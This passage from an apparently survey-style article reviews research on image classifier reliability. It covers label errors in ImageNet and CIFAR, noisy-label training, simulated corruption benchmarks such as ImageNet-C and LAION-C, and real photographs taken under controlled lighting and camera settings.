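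Northcutt and colleagues found signs of such imitation in real networks. They compared 34 networks on the ImageNet images whose labels the crowd workers had corrected. NASNet, a large network, ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a small one, went from last to first. On the full test set the ranking hardly changed, because these images are only 2.9% of those with a clear answer. They estimate that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels if that share reached 9%, which is plausible for uncurated datasets. The experiment does not show whether the large networks learned the errors in training or engineers had tuned them to the flawed test set.

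Beyer and colleagues found more direct evidence that networks learn the biases of the labelling process. Most images labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, which are all ImageNet classes. A classifier that picked one of the valid labels at random would match the original label about 30% of the time. Two strong networks matched it 71% of the time, so they had learned which valid label ImageNet tends to use. Each extra percentage point of accuracy on the original labels was associated with a gain of 0.86 points on the reassessed labels among the weaker half of the networks tested, but only 0.51 points among the stronger half.

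The effect of Volkov and colleagues' new labels depends heavily on how a model was trained. GPT-5.4 and two similar vision-language models gained five to six points. Networks trained on ImageNet itself gained at most 1.2 points, and the strongest of them, EVA-02, gained 0.05. Flawed labels had made the gap between the two groups look larger than it is. The new scoring is also more lenient, since any valid label counts as correct.

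### What wrong labels do in training

Deep networks have enough capacity to memorise labels that carry no information. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced CIFAR-10's training labels with random ones. Standard networks still fitted the training images perfectly but did no better than chance on new images. High confidence on training images is therefore no evidence that the labels are right.

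In the same year, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in *Deep Learning Is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They added 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one in MNIST, and a network still classified more than 90% of the test digits correctly. The two results are compatible because the correct label was still the most common one for each digit in Rolnick's training set. A random label is right one time in ten, so among 101 images of the same digit, about 11 have the correct label and about 10 have each of the wrong ones. With enough images, a network can detect that small difference.

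Such a network can be accurate even when its confidence scores are useless. If its probabilities matched the label frequencies, it would give the right digit a probability of about 11% while being correct most of the time. A network that has memorised its training labels is instead overconfident, giving each label a probability close to 100% even when the label is wrong.

Random flips are fairly harmless because the correct label is still the most common one for every kind of image. Errors that depend on the image can change that. If annotators label a random 20% of stop signs "yield", "stop" is still the majority label for both clear and snowy signs. Now suppose a quarter of the signs are snowy, and annotators mislabel 80% of those and none of the others. The overall error rate is still 20%, but the majority label for snowy stop signs is "yield". A network will learn to label them that way,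 and more data from the same annotators will only make it more certain.

Real human errors follow this second pattern. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) introduced CIFAR-10N, a set of human labels for CIFAR-10's training images that keeps the annotators' mistakes. The errors depended on the individual image as well as its class, and networks memorised them. The paper also warns that comparisons of training methods under artificial noise often conflicted because the injected labels differed by chance.

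Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, create image-dependent errors on purpose. They degrade a CIFAR-10 image, for instance with blur or fog, and ask four different networks to label it. One network, picked at random, supplies the training label, which they attach to the original clean image. They compared these labels with an older set in which the errors come from weak classifiers looking at clean images. When 10 to 20% of labels were wrong, the source of the errors made little difference. At nearly 50% it mattered a great deal:

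| Cause of the wrong labels | Share wrong | Ordinary training | Co-Teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak classifiers | 47.8% | 63.3% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
| Very low contrast | 47.3% | 59.1% | 42.8% | 45.2% |
| Moderate pixel noise | 49.2% | 60.6% | 44.9% | 45.8% |

The last three columns give accuracy on clean test images. Co-Teaching and DivideMix are training methods designed to resist wrong labels. Both assume that a network learns correct labels more easily than wrong ones, so they treat high-loss examples as likely mislabelled. That assumption failed on the degraded images because images from many classes were given the same wrong label. Under moderate pixel noise, the share of images labelled "frog" rose by 22 percentage points, and only 24% of the images with that label showed frogs. Such consistent errors are easy to learn, so the methods kept the mislabelled examples and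 discarded correctly labelled ones.

The benchmark shows that the rate of label errors alone does not predict how much damage they do. It does not compare image-dependent errors with random flips, because the weak classifiers' errors also depend on the image. It is also unclear how closely the injected errors resemble human ones. Labels made from mildly degraded images matched the human answers in CIFAR-10H more closely than the weak classifiers' labels did, but severe degradation made the match worse. The CIFAR-10H annotators saw clean images, so their answers cannot show how people would label badly degraded ones.

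The errors already in ImageNet reduce accuracy less. Beyer and colleagues removed the roughly 10% of training images whose labels disagreed with a strong classifier's predictions. A ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.0% to 76.4% with a standard amount of training, and from 75.9% to 77.4% with ten times as much. The larger gain is consistent with the memorisation result, since a network has more opportunity to fit wrong labels when it trains for longer.

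### Disputed labels and rare classes in wildlife photographs

In *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty*, Hockerts, Stewart and colleagues (2026) found support for keeping images on which annotators disagree, whereas the evidence so far suggests discarding them. They used pictures from a project in Kenya, taken by cameras that automatically photograph passing animals. Volunteers had labelled the pictures, with 12 answers per image. The researchers trained ResNet-50 networks on 700 images of each of 17 species, setting the agreement required to accept a label at 66%, 90% or 100% of the volunteers. They tested the networks on about 10,000 images that an expert had labelled.

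The networks trained at the 66% threshold were the most accurate overall, and their advantage was largest on the test images that volunteers found hardest. The researchers' explanation is that networks need to train on disputed images, which show distant, half-hidden or badly lit animals. A lower threshold admits more wrong labels, but here the added variety improved accuracy more than the wrong labels reduced it. The result also held, though less strongly, in a second dataset from the Serengeti. Training at the 66% threshold did not help networks transfer from one dataset to the other.

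Part of the gain may instead come from training on more distinct images. At the 100% threshold, some species had fewer than 700 images, so the researchers filled the gap with duplicates. The helmeted guineafowl, which benefited most from the lower threshold, had only 351 distinct images at 100%.

Hockerts and colleagues also measured the effect of class imbalance by removing the limit of 700 images per species. At the 66% threshold, the training set held 44,622 images of impala and about 2% as many of warthog, the rarest species. Compared with balanced training, accuracy generally rose for common species and fell for rare ones, typically by about 5 to 10 percentage points. Six species, including warthog, camel and helmeted guineafowl, consistently lost accuracy.

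Accuracy on warthogs fell at the 66% threshold, even though the network had at least as many warthog images as before, because warthogs made up a smaller share of the data. When a network cannot clearly separate two species, it lowers its training loss by favouring the more common one. Adding data therefore helps a rare class only if enough of the new images show it. Networks trained on unbalanced data also mistook the rare Grévy's zebra for the common plains zebra, but seldom the reverse. Volunteers made the same one-way mistake, so comparing their answers with the network's would often not reveal it.

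## Simulated corruptions: noise, blur, light and weather added by software

Researchers can measure the cost of a covariate shift such as fog by adding it to existing test photographs with software.

### How ImageNet-C scores a classifier

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard benchmark for simulated corruptions. It contains 75 altered versions of each ImageNet validation image, made by applying 15 corruptions at five severities.

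| Group | Corruptions | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the graininess of light itself, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, a frosted window, a moving camera, a camera rushing towards an object |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Snowfall, ice on the lens, fog, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG | Lighting conditions, local stretching, low resolution, file compression |

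The software varies details where possible, such as by giving each image its own fog pattern. Researchers may train a network on other alterations but should not use the 15 test corruptions for training. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruptions, including speckle noise and mud spatter, for tuning a method before the final test.

Some corruptions are much harder than others, so the benchmark compares each classifier's errors with those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. For one corruption, let E₁ to E₅ be the classifier's error rates at the five severities, and A₁ to A₅ AlexNet's. The corruption error is

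CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

If the classifier's error rates sum to 2.0 (an average of 40%) and AlexNet's sum to 4.0, the CE is 50%. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average CE over the 15 corruptions. A lower mCE is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition.

A classifier can get a low mCE just by being accurate on clean images. The relative corruption error therefore subtracts each network's clean error rate first. If the classifier in the example misclassifies 10% of clean images and AlexNet 40%, the corruption adds 30 points to the classifier's average error rate and 40 to AlexNet's, so the relative corruption error is 75%. Neither score takes confidence into account.

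### What each corruption costs

In 2019, ResNet-50, a standard network with 50 layers, had an mCE of 76.7%. Its error rate on clean images was 23.9%, or 55% of AlexNet's 43.5%, so corruption removed much of its lead. Its relative mCE was 105%, so corruption raised its error rate slightly more than it raised AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the progress from AlexNet to ResNet on corrupted images came mostly from higher overall accuracy. Some larger designs did better. ResNeXt-101's clean error rate was only three points below ResNet-50's, but its relative mCE was 80%.

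Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report in *Suppress and Diversify* that a ResNet-50 correctly classifies 75.7% of clean images but an average of only 39.2% of the corrupted images in ImageNet-C.

*Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) reports the accuracy of DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, at each severity on 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The table shows some of these results beside the 2019 scores. The two sets are not directly comparable, because the 2019 scores are CEs, which measure a model's errors relative to AlexNet's, and a test with 100 classes is easier.

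| Corruption | ResNet-50, CE (2019) | DeiT-S accuracy, severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 57% | 78.8% | 75.2% | 65.5% |
| Fog | 66% | 68.0% | 53.5% | 38.3% |
| Contrast | 71% | 72.3% | 62.7% | 19.5% |
| Frost | 75% | 73.2% | 59.8% | 54.1% |
| Snow | 78% | 66.9% | 53.7% | 41.9% |
| Motion blur | 78% | 70.3% | 53.2% | 37.3% |

Brightness does the least damage in both cases. DeiT-S's accuracy over the five brightness levels is 78.8%, 77.2%, 75.2%, 71.3% and 65.5%, so each step lowers it by more than the one before. Accuracy drops much more abruptly with contrast, from 62.7% to 44.4% and then to 19.5% over the last two steps. Averaged over the five severities, DeiT-S scores about 54% on contrast, fog and motion blur. That average would mislead an engineer whose camera produces only mild or only severe contrast loss.

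Dividing by AlexNet's errors can also hide how much damage a corruption does. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that AlexNet correctly classified 41% of images with altered brightness but only 8% of those with altered contrast. At those rates, ResNet-50's CE of 57% for brightness would correspond to an error rate of about 34%, and its CE of 71% for contrast to about 65%. In the same tests, a ResNet-50 trained with DINO, a method that learns from unlabelled images, correctly classified 59% of the brightness images and 52% of the contrast images, so contrast is not equally hard for every network.

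*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) collects some of the reasons researchers have proposed for these losses. Many networks rely heavily on texture, and blur removes the fine detail that makes up texture. In CLIP, a family of models trained on images paired with captions, corruption makes the internal features of all images bunch together, so those of different classes lie closer to each other. The bunching gets worse as severity rises.

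The most harmful corruption also depends on the task. In *From Code to Field*, de Andrade, dos Santos and colleagues (2025) used ImageNet-C's software to corrupt 4,000 photographs of mango leaves that were healthy or had one of seven disorders. Elastic stretching was among the least harmful corruptions for the five networks they tested, although it had given ResNet-50 its second-highest CE on ImageNet. A small network designed for mango leaves had the lowest mCE. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 at best, was 0.99 on its easiest corruption and 0.23 on contrast, its hardest. Diagnosis probably depends on discoloured patches, which survive stretching better than a loss of contrast.

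### Training against corruption

Augmentation alters the training photographs so that a network learns to give the same answer despite the changes. AugMix, a method from 2019, passes each photograph through several random chains of simple operations, such as rotating it or reducing its colour levels, and blends the results with the original. The training loss also penalises the network when its predictions differ between versions of the same photograph. The network therefore learns to rely less on features that such alterations easily change.

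Augmentation may help only with corruptions that resemble the alterations used in training. Hendrycks and Dietterich cited earlier work in which training on one type of blur did not protect a network against other types. According to *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025), Mintun, Kirillov and Xie found in 2021 that augmentation methods did well on ImageNet-C only because their alterations were similar to its corruptions. Mintun and colleagues also created ImageNet-C-bar, a test set with ten new corruptions.

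Yang and colleagues' 2026 results allow a check on this claim. The figures after clean accuracy are mCE values, so lower is better:

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 75.7% | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 76.2% | 72.8% | 74.8% |
| ResNet-50, TrivialAugment | 76.7% | 70.3% | 75.5% |
| ResNet-50, Mixup | 76.7% | 71.7% | 71.4% |
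| ResNet-50, modern training recipe | 80.7% | 66.5% | 66.1% |
| ConvNeXt-base, modern training recipe | 84.0% | 53.6% | 53.1% |

TrivialAugment, which applies one random operation to each image, fits the claim. It lowers the mCE by 6.4 points on ImageNet-C but by only 3.9 on the new corruptions. However, AugMix keeps its full improvement on the new corruptions, and Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, helps more on them than on ImageNet-C. The benefit of a method therefore depends on the corruption, though good results on ImageNet-C sometimes extend to other kinds of corruption.

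Yang and colleagues' own method is a clearer example of a gain on one set of corruptions that does not transfer to another. During training, it compares the network's responses to clean and corrupted images and keeps the parts of the first layers whose responses change least. Adding it to AugMix lowered the mCE on ImageNet-C from 72.8% to 68.1% but raised it on ImageNet-C-bar from 74.8% to 75.4%. Clean accuracy fell by about one point.

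In a second paper, *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined which layers benefit from augmentation. They attached simple classifiers to the features at several depths of a ResNet-50 and measured how much accuracy each one lost on corrupted images. AugMix and Mixup reduced this drop in the deep layers but hardly changed it in the first ones.

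The first layers of a related network, ResNet-18, responded more consistently to corrupted images early in training than later. When the researchers stopped updating a ResNet-50's first layers early in training, its average accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 42.5%. Their best variant, which also used an improved training recipe, reached 46.5%, still about 29 points below an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy on clean images.

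ConvNeXt-base, a 2022 design, has the lowest mCE in the table, at 53.6%. Its clean error rate is only about 37% of AlexNet's, so it also loses part of its lead over AlexNet when images degrade.

### Scene depth and combined corruptions

ImageNet-C simulates fog by blending a cloud-like texture over the photograph, regardless of how far away each part of the scene is. ImageNet-3DCC, a 2022 benchmark with 12 corruptions, adds an estimate of each pixel's distance from the camera. Its fog can therefore thicken with distance, obscuring a background tree more than a nearby stop sign. Its simulated defocus can also blur the background while keeping an object at the focal distance sharp.

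The more realistic geometry has not changed the ranking of networks much. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the standard ResNet-50 had an mCE of 73.2% on ImageNet-3DCC, AugMix lowered it to 70.3%, and ConvNeXt-base scored 53.1%. These values are close to those for ImageNet-C, but the two sets may not be equally hard, because mCE depends on how badly the reference network does on each. Depth estimated from a single photograph can be wrong, which makes the simulated fog wrong in the same places.

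Real images often have several faults at once, such as fog and camera shake. Dai and Berleant (2021), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation*, altered CIFAR-10's small photographs twice in sequence, using either two kinds of pixel noise or one kind of noise and a rotation, in both orders. They tested three networks on a clean image set and 68 altered sets, some with only one alteration.

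VGG-19 trained on clean images classified 94.9% of the clean set correctly, an average of 91.1% across all sets, and 86.4% of its worst set. On their worst sets, accuracy fell by about 9 points for AlexNet and 6 points for ResNet-50. Dai and Berleant did not separate the effect of the second alteration from that of the first, so one cannot tell from the results whether two corruptions together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

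Their main claim is that training on doubly altered images makes networks more robust. After such training, accuracy varied less from set to set but averaged 87.4%, compared with 88.3% after training on clean images. AlexNet improved from 85% to between 88% and 90%, while ResNet-50 fell from 89% to between 82% and 85%. The paper's text gives an average worst-set accuracy of 89.6% after training with two alterations, but the detailed results average 85.4%, barely above the 85.0% after clean training.

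### LAION-C: distortions that are rare on the web

ImageNet-C tests how a network copes with unfamiliar images only if the network hasn't seen similar corruptions in training. This was a reasonable assumption for networks trained on ImageNet's curated photographs. But many newer models train on LAION, a huge and largely unfiltered collection of images from the web, where noise, blur, fog and heavy compression are common. Li and colleagues searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found similar pictures. A model may therefore score well only because it trained on such images.

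Li and colleagues created LAION-C to test models trained on images from the web against six artificial distortions that should be rare there. It uses ImageNet photographs from 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, with 273 photographs per class and five intensities per distortion. They set the strongest intensity so that either people or a mid-sized vision transformer did no better than chance.

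They tested 58 vision models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024. For comparison, 19 people completed 11,400 trials in a darkened laboratory. Each participant viewed an image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose one of the 16 classes. The accuracies below are averages over the five intensities, and the last column gives the highest score in the paper's detailed results:

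| Distortion | What the software does | Best human | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar colour | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Glitched | Shifts regions sideways and offsets the colour channels | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image as short line segments | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with 150 to 1,000 shapes | 40.4% | 81.0% |
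| Stickers | Pastes on 100 to 1,200 patches from other photographs | 35.7% | 53.4% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 63.4% | 98.6% |

The best models match or beat the best humans on most distortions. The strongest model overall, the large vision transformer EVA-G, averaged 67.5%. The best human scores averaged 55.2% and the ordinary human scores 47.0%. GPT-4o reached 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%, although it correctly classifies 81.2% of clean ImageNet images, a harder task with 1,000 classes.

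The comparison favours the models in some respects. People had little time, and each participant judged only two of the six distortions, so the best human average combines different people. The models' largest advantages were on the checkerboard and the two distortions that hide the object. Stickers cover 66% of the object at the lowest intensity and 92% at the highest, and Li and colleagues suspect that models then recognise the class from the remaining background. For example, a model could guess a boat from the water around it, but this would fail for a boat on a trailer.

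Models and people also make different mistakes. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency,

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

where two observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. For example, two independent observers who are each right half the time would agree on 50% of images. If they actually agree on 65%, κ is 0.3. Between people and models, κ never exceeded about 0.45.

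Li and colleagues tested whether accuracy on LAION-C is low because the distortions destroy the information needed to classify the images. They trained a large vision transformer further on more than 336,000 ImageNet photographs with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on Stickers, from 45.2% to 80.6% on Mosaic and from 51.2% to 93.6% on Vertical lines. The exact gain on Stickers is uncertain, because the paper's results for each intensity level average to a rise from about 45% to 61%.

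The further training also helps separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Errors that disappear after the model trains on the distortion were epistemic, since better training data removed them. The remaining errors set an upper limit on the aleatoric part, because more training might remove some of them too. By this reasoning, most of the model's errors on Vertical lines were epistemic, while the strongest stickers probably leave many images that nobody could classify reliably.

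### Sorting degradations by cause

Two corruptions with the same name and severity level can differ greatly. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, compare the "Gaussian blur" in ImageNet-C with one from research on image quality. The two blur the same picture by different amounts at the same severity level because ImageNet-C's designers wanted to stress classifiers, while the image-quality researchers wanted steps that people could tell apart.

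Becker and colleagues therefore describe each degradation by its cause and by its visible effect. They distinguish four causes according to where the fault arises:

- the environment, such as fog;
- the sensor and optics, such as sensor noise or poor focus;
- image processing and compression, such as colour errors or JPEG artefacts;
- transfer and system faults, such as a failing circuit board.

Becker and colleagues also list 11 visible effects, including noise, blur and occlusion, and group the combinations of cause and effect that matter in practice into 12 categories. The cause matters because a network that copes with one kind of blur, for example, may fail on another that looks similar. Defocus depends on the lens and the distance to the object, motion blur depends on movement while the shutter is open, and a camera's processor can blur an image by smoothing away noise. Some degradations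 have mixed causes, so Becker and colleagues treat their assignments of causes as conventions.

They also measure how far each severity level differs from the clean image in its pixels, its structure and its representation in a trained network. The levels are unevenly spaced, and for some corruptions a higher level does not always mean more distortion. This may explain why DeiT-S did slightly better on snow at severity 3 (53.7%) than at severity 2 (52.0%). The measurements describe the images and do not predict how hard they are to classify. Becker and colleagues applied the taxonomy to object detectors, which locate objects as well as name them, so its value for comparing classifiers is untested.

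Software corruption isolates one change well, because the scene, object and label stay fixed. But the software edits a finished photograph, after the camera has set the exposure, reduced the noise and compressed the file. On a dark street, a camera may keep its shutter open longer or amplify the signal, so low light also brings motion blur or noise. ImageNet-C varies brightness, blur and noise separately. It also leaves out occlusion, translation and rotation, as *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out.

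Gains on simulated corruptions may disappear on real photographs. Yang and colleagues applied their layer-selection method to Mask2Former, a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. The network's score for overlap with the correct regions rose from 40.8 to 47.1 out of 100 on artificially corrupted scenes, but fell from 47.1 to 46.9 on photographs taken at night or in real fog, rain or snow.

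## Photographs taken under controlled light and camera settings

To study how exposure affects classifiers, researchers photograph the same scenes again and again with different lamps and camera settings.

### How light becomes an image

A lens focuses light onto a sensor, whose cells convert the photons they receive into electrical charge. The camera then amplifies this signal, digitises it and processes it into an image file. Three settings control how bright the image is:

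- Shutter time is how long the sensor collects light. Doubling it doubles the number of photons but also lengthens the blur of anything that moves.
- Aperture is the width of the lens opening. Photographers state it as an f-number, the focal length divided by that width, so the light falls with the square of the f-number. A lens at f/5 admits about ten times as much light as at f/16 but keeps a smaller range of distances in focus.
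- ISO sets how much the camera amplifies the signal. A higher ISO brightens the image without collecting any more light.

Photons arrive at random, so if a cell receives N photons on average, the count varies by about √N from one exposure to the next. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore N/√N, or √N, which is 100 for 10,000 photons and 10 for 100 photons. Raising the ISO 100-fold makes the 100-photon image as bright as the 10,000-photon image, but its noise is still 10% of the signal. If software instead darkens the 10,000-photon image 100-fold, the noise stays near 1% of the signal, apart from rounding, so digital darkening does not reproduce the noise of a photograph taken in dim light.

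Too much light also destroys information, because a full sensor cell records the same maximum value no matter how many more photons arrive. If noise or overexposure erases the number on a speed-limit sign, the uncertainty is aleatoric unless the camera takes a second photograph at a better exposure.

### Photographing a screen in a dark room

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) introduced ImageNet-ES (for "environment" and "sensor") in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet photographs, ten from each of 200 classes, on a large screen in a dark room. They photographed each one with two ceiling lamps on and with them off, using both auto exposure and a grid of manual settings. This produced 202,000 photographs, with 64,000 in the test set.

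The test set has 27 manual settings, which combine three shutter times (1/4 to 1/1000 of a second), three apertures (f/5 to f/16) and three ISO values (250 to 16,000). Across them, the light collected varies about 2,600-fold and the amplification varies 64-fold. The camera and the picture stay still, so even the slowest shutter causes no motion blur.

| Network | Original images | Auto exposure | Average of 27 settings | Best setting |
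|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix and DeepAugment | 87.0% | 53.3% | 61.4% | 84.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| SwinV2-B | 92.0% | 60.1% | 65.6% | 89.0% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

Under auto exposure, ResNet-50 loses 54 points of accuracy, while DINOv2-g, the largest DINOv2 network, loses about 10. At the best camera setting, ResNet-50 loses about 6 points and DINOv2-g about half a point. EfficientNet-B0 at its best setting is more accurate than OpenCLIP-h under auto exposure, although OpenCLIP-h has about 120 times as many parameters.

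Eight of the eleven networks tested were less accurate with auto exposure than with the average manual setting. Baek and colleagues point out that camera makers design auto exposure to please people. Some of the photographs that the networks classified best were so bright that people would struggle to make out the object. The "best setting" column is optimistic because the researchers chose that setting by its accuracy on the test photographs.

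Camera settings affected accuracy more than the lamps did. Turning the lamps on or off changed accuracy by 2.4 to 4.4 points under auto exposure, probably because the camera partly compensated for the change in light, and by up to 18.2 points at fixed settings. With the lamps on, ResNet-50's accuracy was 79.0% across its five best camera settings and 4.5% across its five worst.

### Where simulation and photography disagree

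Baek and colleagues tested whether digital augmentation prepares a network for these photographs by fine-tuning several copies of a ResNet-50 on a small set of ImageNet images. They used random crops and flips for every copy and added stronger alterations for some. The strongest were AugMix and DeepAugment. DeepAugment distorts images by passing them through another network. For other copies, they replaced half of the training images with photographs from the validation half of ImageNet-ES. The ImageNet-C scores below cover the same 200 classes.

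| Added in training | Original images | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| Simple colour changes | 85.8% | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| Colour changes, AugMix and DeepAugment | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| ImageNet-ES photographs | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| All of these | 84.0% | 57.9% | 53.7% |

Strong augmentation raised accuracy on the simulated corruptions in ImageNet-C by 6.4 points but lowered it on the real photographs in ImageNet-ES by half a point. Training on real photographs raised accuracy by 6.2 points on ImageNet-ES and 0.8 on ImageNet-C. This comparison favours training on real photographs, because the training and test photographs come from the same camera, screen and room.

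The half-point drop is too small to show that augmentation does harm, and another result in the same paper suggests it can help. In the first table, the ResNet-50 with AugMix and DeepAugment beats the plain one by 11 points across the manual settings and by 21 under auto exposure. The paper lists a larger pretraining dataset for that network, so augmentation may not explain the whole gain. The network also had far more training with these alterations than the copies given only a short round of further training. A gain on ImageNet-C is therefore weak evidence of a gain on camera photographs, but these results do not rule out such a gain.

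*Measurement Plasticity* (Im, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested seven methods that adapt CLIP to each image at prediction time by comparing its predictions on altered copies. The paper added digital changes of brightness, hue and saturation to those copies, which cannot recover light that the original exposure missed. With these changes, all seven methods lost accuracy on ImageNet-ES, by between 0.3 and 8.1 points.

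### Prints under six lighting settings

The main objection to ImageNet-ES is that a screen emits light, whereas most objects only reflect it. In a room with no other light, a picture of a stop sign on a screen stays visible, but a real stop sign does not. Baek and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and suggested photographing prints or real objects instead.

Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, did so with ImageNet-ES-Diverse. They printed the 1,000 test images on A4 plastic sheets and photographed them under six lighting settings, using two lamps at different brightnesses and from different sides. They kept the 27 manual settings and took five auto-exposure shots under each lighting setting, for a total of 192,000 photographs. These are the average accuracies of 12 networks, which scored 90.7% on the original images:

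| Choice of exposure | Screen (ImageNet-ES) | Prints (ImageNet-ES-Diverse) |
|---|---|---|
| Auto exposure | 59.8% | 34.2% |
| Average of 27 settings | 65.6% | 21.4% |
| One fixed setting for all scenes and networks | 73.4% | 58.3% |
| Lens, which picks the most confident photograph | 85.6% | 59.8% |
| Best photograph of each scene, chosen in hindsight | 95.4% | 77.3% |

The losses are larger on prints, so they do not come from the screen's own light. Under auto exposure, ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 17.6% and DINOv2-g's to 62.8%. But auto exposure still did better than the average manual setting on prints, so it did worse than manual settings only on the screen.

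No single setting suits both datasets. The fixed setting in the table has the highest average accuracy over all the networks and both datasets. With it, ResNet-50 reaches only 49.5% accuracy on the screen photographs, compared with 80.1% at the best setting for those photographs alone.

### Choosing camera settings for the classifier

Lens, the method in the fourth row, adjusts the camera and leaves the network unchanged. It photographs a scene at several settings, runs the classifier on each photograph and keeps the prediction with the highest confidence. It needs no labels or training. Baek and colleagues chose confidence because scores designed to detect unfamiliar classes were worse at identifying usable photographs.

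Lens depends on the network being more confident about photographs that it classifies correctly. If the network is overconfident, Lens can select a bad photograph, which Baek and colleagues give as one reason why it falls short of the accuracy in the last row. That row overstates what better selection could achieve, because a scene counts as correct if the network gets any one of its 27 photographs right, even by luck. The row's accuracy on the screen photographs is 95.4%, higher than the accuracy on the original images.

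Taking all 27 photographs requires 2.41 seconds, while taking the 18 with the shortest shutter times requires only 0.16 seconds. With these 18, a small ResNet-18 kept nearly all its accuracy on the screen (73.7%, against 73.8% with all 27). But on prints, which are darker, accuracy fell from 34.6% to 25.1%, still above the 13.1% achieved with auto exposure.

Im and colleagues' method, MVP, combines several photographs instead of relying on one. It compares the early-layer features of each photograph with typical features of ImageNet images and keeps the five closest matches. It then makes 64 cropped or flipped versions of each of the five, keeps the 3% with the lowest entropy, and chooses the class by a vote among them. A version of CLIP scored 84.4% on the screen and 64.7% on prints with Lens, and 87.9% and 67.3% with MVP. Including all 27 photographs in the vote without any selection gave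 87.3% and 66.4%, so selecting five added less than a percentage point. Im and colleagues recommend the method for static scenes, such as those in fixed surveillance and inspection.

Improving exposure may also require less computation than using a better network. *Resource-Adaptivity Beyond the Model* (2026) reports that compressed networks with adaptive camera settings often outperform higher-precision networks with auto exposure. A simple entropy-based rule achieved much of the same benefit without running the classifier on every candidate photograph.

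### Photographing the prints again

A print adds its own faults to the photograph, and the researchers' choices of print size and framing affect how much detail survives. Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, tested how much this matters. They reprinted 20 of the images in ImageNet-ES-Diverse and photographed them with another camera at five light levels, using the same 27 manual settings. They varied the size of the print and the zoom, and tested the same set of 12 networks. The second column gives the size of one image after cropping:

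| Set-up | Cropped size (pixels) | Auto exposure | Lens | Best photograph in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released photographs of the 20 images | 278 × 208 | 28.4% | 49.0% | 74.6% |
| Small print, wide view | 310 × 235 | 53.9% | 52.3% | 79.2% |
| Small print, zoomed in | 840 × 635 | 60.9% | 59.5% | 81.3% |
| Large print, wide view | 1925 × 1435 | 86.3% | 85.1% | 94.7% |
| Large print, zoomed in | 5185 × 3855 | 87.6% | 87.0% | 95.8% |

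Auto exposure scored two to three times as high in the new photographs as in the released ones, and Lens lost its 20-point advantage. With only 20 images, auto exposure's small lead over Lens means little, but chance is unlikely to explain the loss of a 20-point gap. When the prints were large, Lens still raised the accuracy of the weaker networks, the ResNets and EfficientNet-B0, by 2 to 9 points, while most of the stronger networks did slightly better with auto exposure.

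Yuan and colleagues could not establish why the released photographs are so much harder to classify. They look darker and blurrier than the new ones. The camera may have set its exposure for the large white sheet and so underexposed the small picture in the middle. The white sheet alone probably does not explain the difference, because the first new set-up also has a small picture on a white page. Printing quality, focus, lamps and the camera's software may also contribute.

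The new photographs also help explain the mixed results on augmentation. Under auto exposure, with small prints and a wide view, the plain ResNet-50 scored 20.0% and the version trained with AugMix and DeepAugment scored 64.3%. With large prints and the same view, they scored 70.0% and 71.0%. The augmented network's advantage therefore seems to depend on how much fine detail the photograph has lost.

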